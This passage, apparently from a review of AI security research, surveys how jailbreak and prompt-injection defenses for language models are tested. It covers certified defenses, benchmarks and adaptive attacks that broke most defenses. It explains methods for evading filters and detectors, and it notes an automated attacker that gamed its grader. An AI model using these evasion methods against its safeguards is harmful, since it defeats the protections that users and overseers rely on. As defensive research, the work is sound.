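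The method becomes slow if the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the request, because the system must then try erasing every combination. Protecting against six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, even with the small classifier and prompts that averaged about 14 tokens.

The guarantee also requires the harmful request to remain in the prompt word for word. If an attacker rewrites it as a scene in a story, no shortened version of the prompt matches the original request, and detection depends entirely on whether the filter recognizes the new text as harmful. Kumar and colleagues left changes to the request itself for future work.

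### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied smoothing to the language model's own answers. The system makes N copies of the prompt, replaces a random q% of the characters in each, and has the model answer them all. A judge classifies each answer as jailbroken or not, and the system returns one of the answers in the majority group. This reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for a gibberish suffix, from 98% on the open model Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both.

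The proof assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. Given k, one can calculate the probability α that a single altered copy stops the attack. The probability that the vote stops it is then

Σ (N choose t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

With ten copies, voting raises the chance of stopping a fragile attack from 80% (α = 0.8) to 99.4%, but it lowers the chance of stopping a sturdy one from 10% (α = 0.1) to about 0.2%.

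SmoothLLM's guarantee is much weaker than a certificate for images, which covers every input within a fixed distance, whatever the attacker does. SmoothLLM's covers only attacks with a certain weakness, and an attacker can look for one without it. Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive version of GCG, which did no better than the original, but that is evidence from only one attack.

The assumption isn't strictly true even of ordinary attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed more and more characters in GCG suffixes and found that the success rate declined gradually instead of dropping to zero. For random replacements on Llama 2, their fitted curve is

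success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

This gives about 4% after six changed characters and levels off at 1.3%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that an attack with at least k changed characters succeeds with probability at most ε. This is more realistic, but they estimate ε from existing attacks, so the guarantee doesn't cover a suffix designed to survive the changes.

Rephrasing gets around the assumption more simply, because a few random typos seldom change what a story means. Robey and colleagues tested PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request. SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4. The typos also interfere with ordinary use. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a common-sense test fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against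 Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the typos with rewrites that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries, but it has no formal guarantee.

### Certificates for changed tokens

Later work certifies against changes to the request itself, as long as they are few. Chen and colleagues smooth a detector that judges whether a prompt is harmful. In one version, the system hides each token with probability β and averages the detector's verdicts over many such copies. If an attacker changes d tokens, the system hides all of them in a share β^d of the copies, and in those copies the detector receives the same text as before. Its average score can therefore fall by at most 1 − β^d:

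score after the attack ≥ score before − (1 − β^d)

Suppose β is 0.9 and the detector flags 95% of the copies of a harmful request. After a change of two tokens, it still flags at least 95% − 19% = 76%. If the system blocks a prompt whenever the detector flags at least half of its copies, it is guaranteed to block this request even after five tokens are changed. But with β this high, the detector has to recognize harmful requests with nine-tenths of the text missing.

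In practice, the certified changes are small. A version that replaces tokens at random, with GPT-4o as the detector, had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on AdvBench. A Llama 3 detector reached 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only a suffix. Harmful requests in AdvBench average about 16 tokens by Kumar and colleagues' count, so a radius of two covers replacing about one token in eight. This would include swapping a word for a synonym, but not rewriting the request as a story.

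Testing these defenses only with attacks would have made them look much more robust. Chen and colleagues built a stronger suffix attack with full access to the defended system. It cut the robustness of four deterministic defenses to between 0% and 2%, while SmoothLLM, which is randomized, kept 62% to 68%. They suspect that the randomness disrupted the attack's search, as it did with some image defenses, and that SmoothLLM's true worst-case robustness is much lower.

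In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduce the loss of usefulness by training Llama 3 to cope with missing text. Their method kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for character noise. It also reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. The guarantee covers only prompts with up to a certain number of changed tokens, while the 1.2% is a test result for particular attacks.

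### What happens when attackers rephrase

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) tested erase-and-check and SmoothLLM against 100 jailbreaks written in fluent language, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. The jailbreaks came mostly from public sources and were not adapted to the defenses. The table shows the share that succeeded on six open models.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
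|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 43% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% |

On average, neither defense helped noticeably, and the choice of model mattered far more. The differences for individual models should be interpreted with caution. Erase-and-check only blocks prompts, so it should not be able to make DeepSeek-R1 comply more often, and the rise from 0% to 11% probably reflects variation in the model's answers or in the judging. The success rate under erase-and-check was the same whether the system erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. We would expect this if the harmful meaning runs through the whole text, because erasing the end would not uncover a plainer request.

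The attacks fall outside the conditions of both proofs, so these results don't contradict either one. A proof that covers rephrasing would need a set containing every way of making the same harmful request. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) moves toward this by defining regions of harmful content as boxes in a numerical space and checking whether a classifier flags everything inside them. All three toxicity classifiers tested, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, had gaps in every box. Some of these gaps may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. Even if a classifier had no gaps, someone would still have to judge whether the boxes contain the requests attackers make.

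## Low attack success on fixed sets of jailbreak prompts

No certificate covers every way of wording a harmful request, so designers of language-model defenses mostly rely on tests. They run a standard collection of attacks and report the attack success rate. A rate near zero became the usual milestone. Many defenses reached it, but adaptive attackers then broke nearly all the defenses they targeted.

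### How the benchmarks work

A jailbreak benchmark combines a list of forbidden goals with a set of attacks, a grader and a success rate. For the best-known one, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, wrote 510 goals, such as producing malware or harassing someone. They based the list on the usage policies of four AI companies and tried to leave out requests that many people would make for good reasons. A test has three steps:

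1. An attack method turns each goal into one or more inputs.
2. The model answers each input with up to 512 tokens.
3. A grader decides whether each answer carries out the goal.

For a goal y, an attack g and a model f, the success rate is

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) · Σ c(f(x_i), y)

Here x_1, …, x_N are the inputs that the attack produces, and the grader c returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An answer counts as a success if the model clearly attempts what the goal describes, even if, for example, its malicious code has errors. The rate therefore measures how often the model attempts the task, not how much harm its answers could do.

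The first HarmBench comparison covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. Some attacks reuse jailbreaks that people had already written. Others, such as GCG, search for new text against each model but use the same search procedure whatever the defense. Every model failed against at least one attack, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones of the same family.

Prompt injection benchmarks test agents, language models that can use tools such as email. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing the tasks and goals within each setting gives 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 in the current version.

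In each case, the attacker's text is somewhere an outsider could have put it, such as the body of an email. After the agent finishes, a program checks the state of the simulated setting, for example whether money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the grader because an injection that takes over the agent might take over the grader too. They also count how many user tasks the agent completes.

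Even within a fixed set, the attack success rate depends a lot on the attacker's effort. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four generic injections on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the best succeeded in almost half the cases. Choosing whichever of the four worked best in each case raised the success rate by ten percentage points.

### Why a rate near zero became the milestone

Jailbreaks have no natural limit like the norm ball, so a benchmark uses a finite list of prompts and gives designers a single number to try to lower, the attack success rate. Before HarmBench, these rates were hard to compare because earlier work used different test procedures, of which Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine. They also showed that the length of the model's answer, which nobody had standardized, could change the success rate by up to 30%.

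Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) note in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that a single successful injection can cause real harm, so an attack success rate of zero is a natural target for security. By 2024, researchers had reported rates of almost 0% for several defenses on standard benchmarks.

The benchmarks' designers had warned against relying on such figures. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that it is extremely easy to build a weak defense that stops any particular attack. They intended researchers to keep adding attacks to AgentDojo, but many defense designers ran only the fixed ones that came with it. Mazeika and colleagues left filters and other external safeguards out of their comparison because each would need its own adaptive attack. They thought an existing set of attacks would be enough to judge defenses trained into the model itself, though. Later tests showed that this was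 too optimistic.

### An early warning from human attackers

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) tested four defended versions of Llama 3 8B against experienced red-teamers using an ordinary chat window. Up to three red-teamers, one after another, could try each of 240 HarmBench goals, with 30 minutes per person. Other people and a GPT-4o grader then checked the apparent successes. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks and counted a goal as achieved if any of them worked.

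| Defense | How it works | Six automated attacks combined | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR (Circuit Breakers) | Disrupts the model's internal activity on harmful topics | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | Trains the model against attacks on its internal activity | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | Trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | Commercial model that uses a method related to RR | 0% (its designers' own tests) | 70.4% |

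A successful attack took 13 to 17 minutes on average. The automated results did not predict which defenses would do better against people. CYGNET had the lowest success rate for automated attacks, but people broke it more often than RR.

Part of the gap comes from the rules, which let the red-teamers hold a conversation but limited the automated attacks to a single message. The red-teamers needed more than one turn for 92% of their successful jailbreaks, so the study cannot separate the effect of human skill from that of a longer conversation. Real users can also send several messages, so the red-teamers' higher success rates are a better guide to what a determined user could do.

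### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues ran a broader test in 2025, covering twelve defenses of four kinds: special prompts, training on attacks, filters, and checks that rely on a secret. For each defense, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work from four methods. All four methods repeatedly propose an attack, score it, keep the best attempts and revise them.

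- **Gradient search** uses the model's gradient to choose which tokens to replace. Nasr and colleagues found it unreliable and used it on only one defense.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to attack. The attacker gets five tries in a session and sees the defended system's answer and a score after each. Training then makes high-scoring behavior more likely.
- **Evolutionary search** keeps a pool of promising injections. One language model rewrites them and another scores the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per case.
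- **Human attackers** took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

The table compares how ten of the defenses performed in earlier or static tests and against the automated adaptive attacks. The figures for the four filters and MELON are for agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | What it does | Earlier or static tests | Adaptive attack |
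|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted from untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 4% | 95% or more |
| Circuit Breakers | Disrupts internal activity on harmful topics | 8.3% (Li and colleagues) | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters text with a small classifier | 15% | 90% |
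| PromptGuard | Filters text with a small classifier | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a small classifier | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Google's proprietary filter | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Missed almost no attacks | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

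The other two were RPO, which adds an optimized defensive prompt, and StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions separate from data. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and in every case tried against StruQ. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand to make sure they did not come from scoring errors.

The static figures depend heavily on the model that the defense protects. Spotlighting's 1% was measured on MetaSecAlign, where the static attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without any defense. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, it never succeeded, even with no defense, so a designer who tested on that model could have reported a perfect score for a defense that did nothing. The table leaves out GPT-5 Mini for this reason. Evolutionary search succeeded against the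 undefended GPT-5 Mini 75% of the time.

The attacks did worst on GPT-5 Mini, where success rates ranged from 47% with Spotlighting to 81% with Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these rates. Spotlighting may have made this model somewhat harder to attack, but the drop from 75% to 47% is weak evidence because search results vary a lot from run to run.

People and the search program both attacked the same 29 combinations of defense, model and task. The program succeeded on 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded on each. However, this compares a single run of the program with up to several hundred people. Among the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the program. So the group's 100% success rate is probably due as much to its size and variety as to individual skill.

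### Why the prompts, filters and secrets failed

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching emphasize the user's task, on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from it. Attackers got around this by presenting the malicious action as a step the task required, so the model could follow the injection while still trying to help the user. Debenedetti and colleagues had predicted in 2024 that repeating the user's request would not withstand adaptive attacks. RPO's prompt, which was optimized against known attacks, did not stop new ones.

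Like image detectors, the filters were vulnerable to an attacker who searches for an input that fools both the filter and the model. Many of the successful injections read like ordinary office messages. A filter strict enough to stop them would also block many real messages, and some of these filters already blocked too much. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of AgentDojo's user tasks with either Protect AI or PIGuard, compared with 74% with no defense. Stacking several filters did not solve the problem. AI companies' production classifiers usually have a narrower goal, such as preventing universal jailbreaks in one domain.

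Data Sentinel gives a model the untrusted text along with a secret word to repeat. If the model fails to repeat the word, the system flags the text as containing an injection that has changed the model's goal. One attack passed this check by redefining the task in a way that still let the model repeat the secret word.

MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action must come from the untrusted text. An attacker who knows this can write an injection that takes effect only in the run with the user's request. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, a search-based attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% with full knowledge. MELON therefore depends partly on attackers not knowing its design, which violates Kerckhoffs' principle.

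### Training on stored attacks

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model on examples of attacks, in the hope that it will also resist new ones. Many of the successful attacks on these defenses imitated instructions from the system's operator. Nasr and colleagues compare the failures to those of image classifiers trained on precomputed or weak attacks. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training avoided this problem by computing new attacks throughout training.

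Doing the same is expensive for language models. GCG needs about 20 minutes to write one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, so a developer cannot start from scratch for every update. Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of attacks and improved it as the model changed. Their method, R2D2, works as follows:

1. Take eight attacks from a pool of 180.
2. Improve each with five steps of GCG against the current model.
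3. Update the model to resist them.
4. Repeat 500 times, replacing a fifth of the pool after every 50 updates.

The update reduces the loss

L = −log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(r | x) + L_chat

Here x is the attacked request, t is the start of the harmful answer the attack is meant to elicit, and r is a fixed refusal. The first term makes the harmful opening less likely, and the second makes the refusal more likely. L_chat is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful.

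GCG succeeded against the model trained with R2D2 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% for the next most robust model, Llama 2 13B. But R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as the rewording attack PAIR. Image classifiers trained against one norm are likewise only partly protected against others. The R2D2 model also scored slightly lower than a comparable model on a test of general conversation (6.0 against 6.5). Updating attacks during training is therefore better than training on a stored set, but the developer still has to choose which kinds of attack to include.

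### Errors in the grading

Graders can make a defense look better or worse than it is. Early tests looked for standard refusal phrases and counted every other answer as a successful attack. Mazeika and colleagues found that this method agreed with human judgments 70% of the time, while the grader they trained for HarmBench agreed 93% of the time. Phrase matching was right on only 28% of a set of harmless paragraphs and only 45% of answers that began with a refusal but then gave the harmful content.

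An automated attack may also learn to exploit the grader instead of breaking the defense. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their automated attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times. This worked because language models tend to echo repeated text, so the higher score didn't measure any weakness in the defense. HarmBench prohibits tuning attacks against its main grader and provides a second grader for use during development.

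Separate graders can still make the same mistakes. On about 600 human-labeled answers, HarmBench's main grader made 41 errors and the second made 51. Both were wrong on the same 26 answers, whereas we would expect an overlap of only three or four if their errors were unrelated. An attack tuned to fool one grader would therefore often fool the other, although Mazeika and colleagues considered the graders different enough.

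The same problem arises when the defense is itself a classifier. If a filter and a grader both fail to recognize harmful content in an unusual format, the filter lets the answer through, the grader marks it as safe, and the test counts a success for the defense. An independent human check would catch this, but it costs more.

Grading by program avoids some of these errors but can introduce others. Agent Security Bench, another test for prompt injection, gave agents attacker-controlled tools they had not selected and counted any use of these tools as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to 9.25% with no defense. In AgentDojo, they found injections that overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent failed its task even if it ignored the attacker. After they fixed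 this and some overly strict checks, GPT-4o completed 72% of tasks under attack, up from 61%.

### Testing practice since 2025

Designers and benchmark builders have begun to use adaptive attacks more often. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (March 2025) tested such attacks on 16 AgentDojo cases. Against a detector based on a language model, the attacks' success rate rose from 0% to 31%. That is only five successes in 16 cases, but it showed that a 0% success rate could be misleading.

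Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested their own defense this way. Their filter, the Sanitizer, rewrites the text that an agent's tools return and removes anything that looks like an injected instruction. With the filter in place, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 0%. They then attacked the filter on AgentDojo's Slack tasks in three stages, moving to the next stage only when the earlier ones had failed. The table shows how much each stage added to the attack success rate.

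| Stage | PromptArmor (an earlier filter) | Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's standard attack | 8.0% | 0% |
| Seven templates that disguise the injection as harmless information | +64.0 points | +12.5 points |
| Ten rounds of adaptive rewriting | +3.5 points | +17.5 points |
| Total | 75.5% | 30.0% |

Most of PromptArmor's failures came from the seven fixed templates. A better static test would have exposed this weakness. More of the Sanitizer's failures, however, came from adaptive rewriting than from the templates, so the 30% attack success rate is a much better guide to its robustness than the 0%, though a stronger attacker might raise it.

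Research on detecting jailbreaks has seen similar tests. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, attacked several earlier detectors that monitor a model's internal activity. They measured the share of attacks that both jailbreak the model and escape detection:

evasion rate = ASR × (1 − detection rate)

In a test of the detector HiddenDetect, 81% of the attacks jailbroke Llama 2 and 78% also evaded the detector, so it caught only about 4% of the successful jailbreaks. The same paper introduces a detector that still caught 85% under the paper's own adaptive attack against it. This is better evidence than a static test, but many image defenses also survived their designers' adaptive attacks and then failed against attacks by outsiders.

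Existing defenses for web agents also do poorly against adaptive attacks. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents that browse websites and may meet malicious pop-ups. An attacker who knew the defense could revise the pop-up for up to ten rounds. An attack succeeded only if the agent completed the harmful action, such as downloading a file, before the defense raised an alarm. On average, attacks succeeded about 92% of the time across ten defense setups for agents that see only screenshots and eleven for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. They also report that designers in this area still usually test against fixed attacks.

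Adaptive testing has spread, but it is not yet routine. Researchers still test new defenses on AgentDojo. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a model to check an agent's actions before they happen, reports results on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. A designer who reports such scores can still add an adaptive attack, and readers should look for one before treating a low attack success rate as evidence of robustness.

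### What fixed tests are good for

Stored attacks are cheap to run because each needs only an answer from the model and a decision from the grader. Li and colleagues estimate that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks. A developer can therefore rerun the whole set after every update to check quickly whether an old jailbreak works again. A high success rate is also conclusive evidence that a defense will fail against adaptive attackers, since they can use public attacks as well as invent new ones.

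Fixed tests also resemble what many real attackers do. Someone with little skill or patience may copy a jailbreak from a website and give up if it fails. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against such people, even though experts can get past them. Their competition somewhat supports counting failed attempts. On one task, with a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. This would matter to a company that wants fewer incidents, but much less to one that must prevent every serious incident. The share rose with some other defenses, perhaps because different people attacked them.

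A low attack success rate on a fixed set can therefore be a reasonable milestone if the developer states it narrowly. The developer should claim that a named set of attacks fails against a particular version of the system, and report the grader and the false refusal rate. As the case of GPT-5 Mini shows, the developer should also report how the same model does without the defense. HarmBench reserves 410 of its 510 goals for final testing and forbids designers from tuning on them, but the goals are public, so the rule depends on designers' honesty. For a stronger check, a developer can keep some attacks private and replace them as models learn to refuse the old ones.

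## Exactly defined failures as test problems

A test with harmful requests measures both whether the defense prevents harmful answers and whether the grader recognizes them. To separate the two, some researchers replace "harmful" with a failure that anyone can check, such as the appearance of a particular word. They take the norm ball in image research as their model. They argue that a defense that cannot prevent a simple failure is unlikely to prevent a complicated one.

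### The Purple Problem

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) defines failure as any output containing the word "purple", with or without a capital letter. A program can detect this instantly.

The Purple Problem paper divides every jailbreak defense into two stages, definition and enforcement. The developer first defines which outputs are unsafe, using written rules or labeled examples, and then enforces that definition by training the model, changing or screening its inputs, or checking its outputs. Let D* be the set of outputs that really are unsafe, and D̂ the set that the developer's definition covers. An attacker who gets an output that is in D* but not in D̂ has exploited a bad definition, while one who gets an output in D̂ has beaten the enforcement. In the Purple Problem the two sets are identical, so every successful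 attack is a failure of enforcement.

Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that invite the word, such as what color red and blue make together, and kept 285 of them for testing. They defended three open models with about 7 billion parameters each, gave the attacker white-box access, and measured

defense success rate = P(L(x) ∉ D*), for prompts x drawn from a given attack

where L(x) is the model's answer to x.

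Fine-tuning, the first defense, trained the model to prefer an answer without the word "purple" to one that contained it for each training question. To attack the fine-tuned model, Kim and colleagues used GCG to search for a gibberish suffix that made it begin its answers to ten training questions with "Purple", then added the suffix to the test questions.

The second defense was a form of adversarial training. They collected ten such suffixes, added one at random to half of the training questions and trained the model further. They tested it on ten new suffixes, then ran the search again on the newly trained model. The table gives the defense success rate at each stage.

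| Stage | Llama-IT | Vicuna | Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense, ordinary questions | 11.6% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| Fine-tuned, ordinary questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned, with suffixes | At most 1.1% | At most 3.5% | At most 1.8% |
| Adversarially trained, unseen suffixes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarially trained, re-optimized suffixes | 8.7% | 0% | 7.7% |

The search had produced the unseen suffixes against the earlier, fine-tuned model, so they were new to the defended model but not adapted to it. The 100% on them therefore doesn't show that the defense generalizes to adaptive attacks.

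Training made the attack harder. On Llama-IT, a 20-token suffix and 100 search steps were enough to break the original model. Breaking the fine-tuned model took at least 100 tokens and 500 steps, and breaking the adversarially trained one took 300 tokens and 2,300 steps.

These results do not rule out adversarial training with fresh attacks, because Kim and colleagues used only ten stored suffixes.

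Kim and colleagues also added three defenses that work on the input. Paraphrasing the prompt stopped almost every ordinary suffix, but only 10.2% to 37.5% of attacks designed to keep the suffix intact through the paraphrase. A filter for improbable text caught all the ordinary suffixes, but at most 24.2% of attacks when the attacker padded the prompt with plain prose. Showing the model examples of refusals did worst, stopping 0% to 6.7% of adaptive attacks.

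### Why an output filter solves the problem

A simple program does better than all of these defenses. It searches the finished answer for "purple" and, if it finds the word, returns a refusal instead. No prompt can get the word past this filter, because it ignores the prompt and applies the exact definition of the failure.

This suggests that a developer with a reliable check on outputs should use it directly instead of hoping that training will generalize. Kim and colleagues point out that the same approach solves many safety benchmarks. For example, the toxicity test in DecodingTrust counts an answer as toxic if Perspective API, a public tool, scores it above 0.5. Five language models had toxicity rates between 32% and 92.1% on this test. When every answer that scored above 0.5 was blocked, all five rates fell to 0%, with no loss on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test.

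But the perfect score only shows that the filter and the grader agree, because they are the same tool. Other graders make poor filters because they block too much. Kim and colleagues used HarmBench's grader to filter Llama-2-chat's answers on SQuAD, and it rejected 64.3% of them, which cut the model's score from 51.7% to 16.8%.

The Purple Problem defines failure exactly, so it can't reveal flaws in a definition. A user can still get the color's name in French or spelled backwards, and the rules don't count this as a failure, whereas a chatbot that gave instructions for a weapon in French would certainly have failed. Filtering also takes time, and a system that checks only complete answers can't show them to the user as it writes them.

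The problem is therefore useful mainly for testing defenses that are not allowed to run the check themselves. Under that rule, it tests whether training or input screening still works against attacks the designer did not foresee. Other test problems don't need the rule, because the tester has a check that the defended system cannot easily use.

### Redwood Research's injury project

An earlier project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, relied on human judgment. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that had to add one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt without introducing any injury to a character. One language model proposed sentences, and a second, much smaller one rejected those it classified as injurious. Contractors without special training could usually recognize an injury, but a developer could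 not pay people to read every sentence that a deployed system produced.

The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labeled examples from fan fiction. They then added three kinds of adversarial examples in turn:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand, looking for injuries that the classifier missed.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased such examples to produce 12,514 more.
3. Contractors wrote another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements.

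They set the classifier to reject any sentence it considered more than about 0.2% likely to be injurious. This threshold blocked around a quarter of harmless examples, but it lowered story quality only slightly because the system could propose another sentence. Raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

The final classifier missed two of the 2,447 injurious examples in a test set of 100,033 new examples. The original classifier, which had no adversarial training, also missed two. With so few failures, the true miss rate on injurious examples could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could not show whether adversarial training had helped.

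Deliberate attacks gave a clearer result. Contractors with the tool took 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The inputs that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of the failures were old weaknesses that training had not removed.

The team later concluded that its first announcement had been too positive and that it had fallen well short of its aim of building a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced text describing an injury. After the paper came out, one member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and found a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this sentence a 0.10% chance of being injurious, which was low enough to pass.

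The team suggested several explanations. Contractors had mostly submitted borderline cases, so the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The researchers had updated it only once while collecting examples with the tool, and they suspected it had learned to recognize the style of these attacks instead of the injuries. The classifier was also too small to learn much from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it passed more than 99% of the tool-written validation examples, though most described injuries.

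Because of these problems, the team did not regard the project as a convincing negative result either. Better choices might have produced a robust classifier. The team moved on to simpler tasks that a program could check, to run experiments faster.

### Bird or bicycle

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, Gilmer and colleagues objected that real attackers are seldom limited to small changes. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) tried to remove that limit while keeping failures easy to check. They proposed a contest in which a classifier labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. The attacker has the classifier's code and weights and may submit any picture, but it counts only if every human judge agrees that it plainly shows a bird or plainly shows a bicycle. The classifier loses if it confidently gives the other label.

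The rules make the defender's job easier than in most image research. The classifier may decline to answer on any attacked picture, as long as it correctly labels at least 80% of a private set of ordinary ones. Requiring the judges to be unanimous also removes disputes about what a distorted picture shows. But a single confident mistake breaks the defense. The first defense to survive 90 days of attacks while prizes are on offer would win half of the prize money.

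Brown and colleagues wanted to begin their contest with a warm-up against three fixed attacks. Two made small changes to pixels, and the third moved or rotated the picture. The researchers expected many entries to pass by fitting these attacks without becoming robust to others, and saw this as a reason for the full contest.

According to the contest's web page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet scored 1.6% and 4.0% on the two pixel attacks. In December 2019, fifteen months after the first entries, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted an adversarially trained network that scored 100% on all three attacks. Each score covers the 80% of pictures on which the network was most confident. The organizers announced that they were checking the entry and preparing the full contest.

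The contest seems never to have opened. The page still describes it as in preparation, and the code last changed in September 2020, according to *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, Good First Issue's listing of the project. The only results are therefore for fixed attacks, which the organizers had considered inadequate.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Failure is even clearer in the board game Go, because the rules decide who won. In 2022, researchers trained an attacking program that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The attacker loses to human amateurs, even though KataGo plays far better than any human. *Adversarial policies in Go* explains that the attacker builds a group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's stones in turn. KataGo predicts with high confidence that it will win until after it can no longer save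 its surrounding stones. People easily learn to avoid this "cyclic" attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) thought Go should be a favorable case because the programs are already superhuman on average, the attacker has few legal moves, and a program does not have to play worse in general to resist attacks. They set two main goals: the program should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, and training an attacker to beat it should take a lot of computing. The attacker could query the program's network but not see its weights.

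They tested three defenses:

- **Training on known positions.** Since December 2022, KataGo's developer had started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions that arise in the cyclic attack.
- **Repeated rounds.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds.
- **A different network.** They built a new Go program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that such programs normally use.

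They then trained new attackers against each one. The table shows how often these attackers won. Each position searched is roughly one step of looking ahead, and KataGo is superhuman when it searches about 64 or more positions per move.

| Defense | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions (December 2023) | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
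| Known positions (May 2024) | Cyclic, with a larger group | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained without seeing the earlier rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Same attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, by the attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did stop the attacks they were trained on. Training KataGo on known positions cut the original attacker's win rate to 0%. Training the attacker further against the defended program brought its win rate back to 92%, using 8% of the computing that had gone into the defense. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo usually learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest attacker, and then lost to a variant with a differently shaped group, even though the variants look hardly different to a human player.

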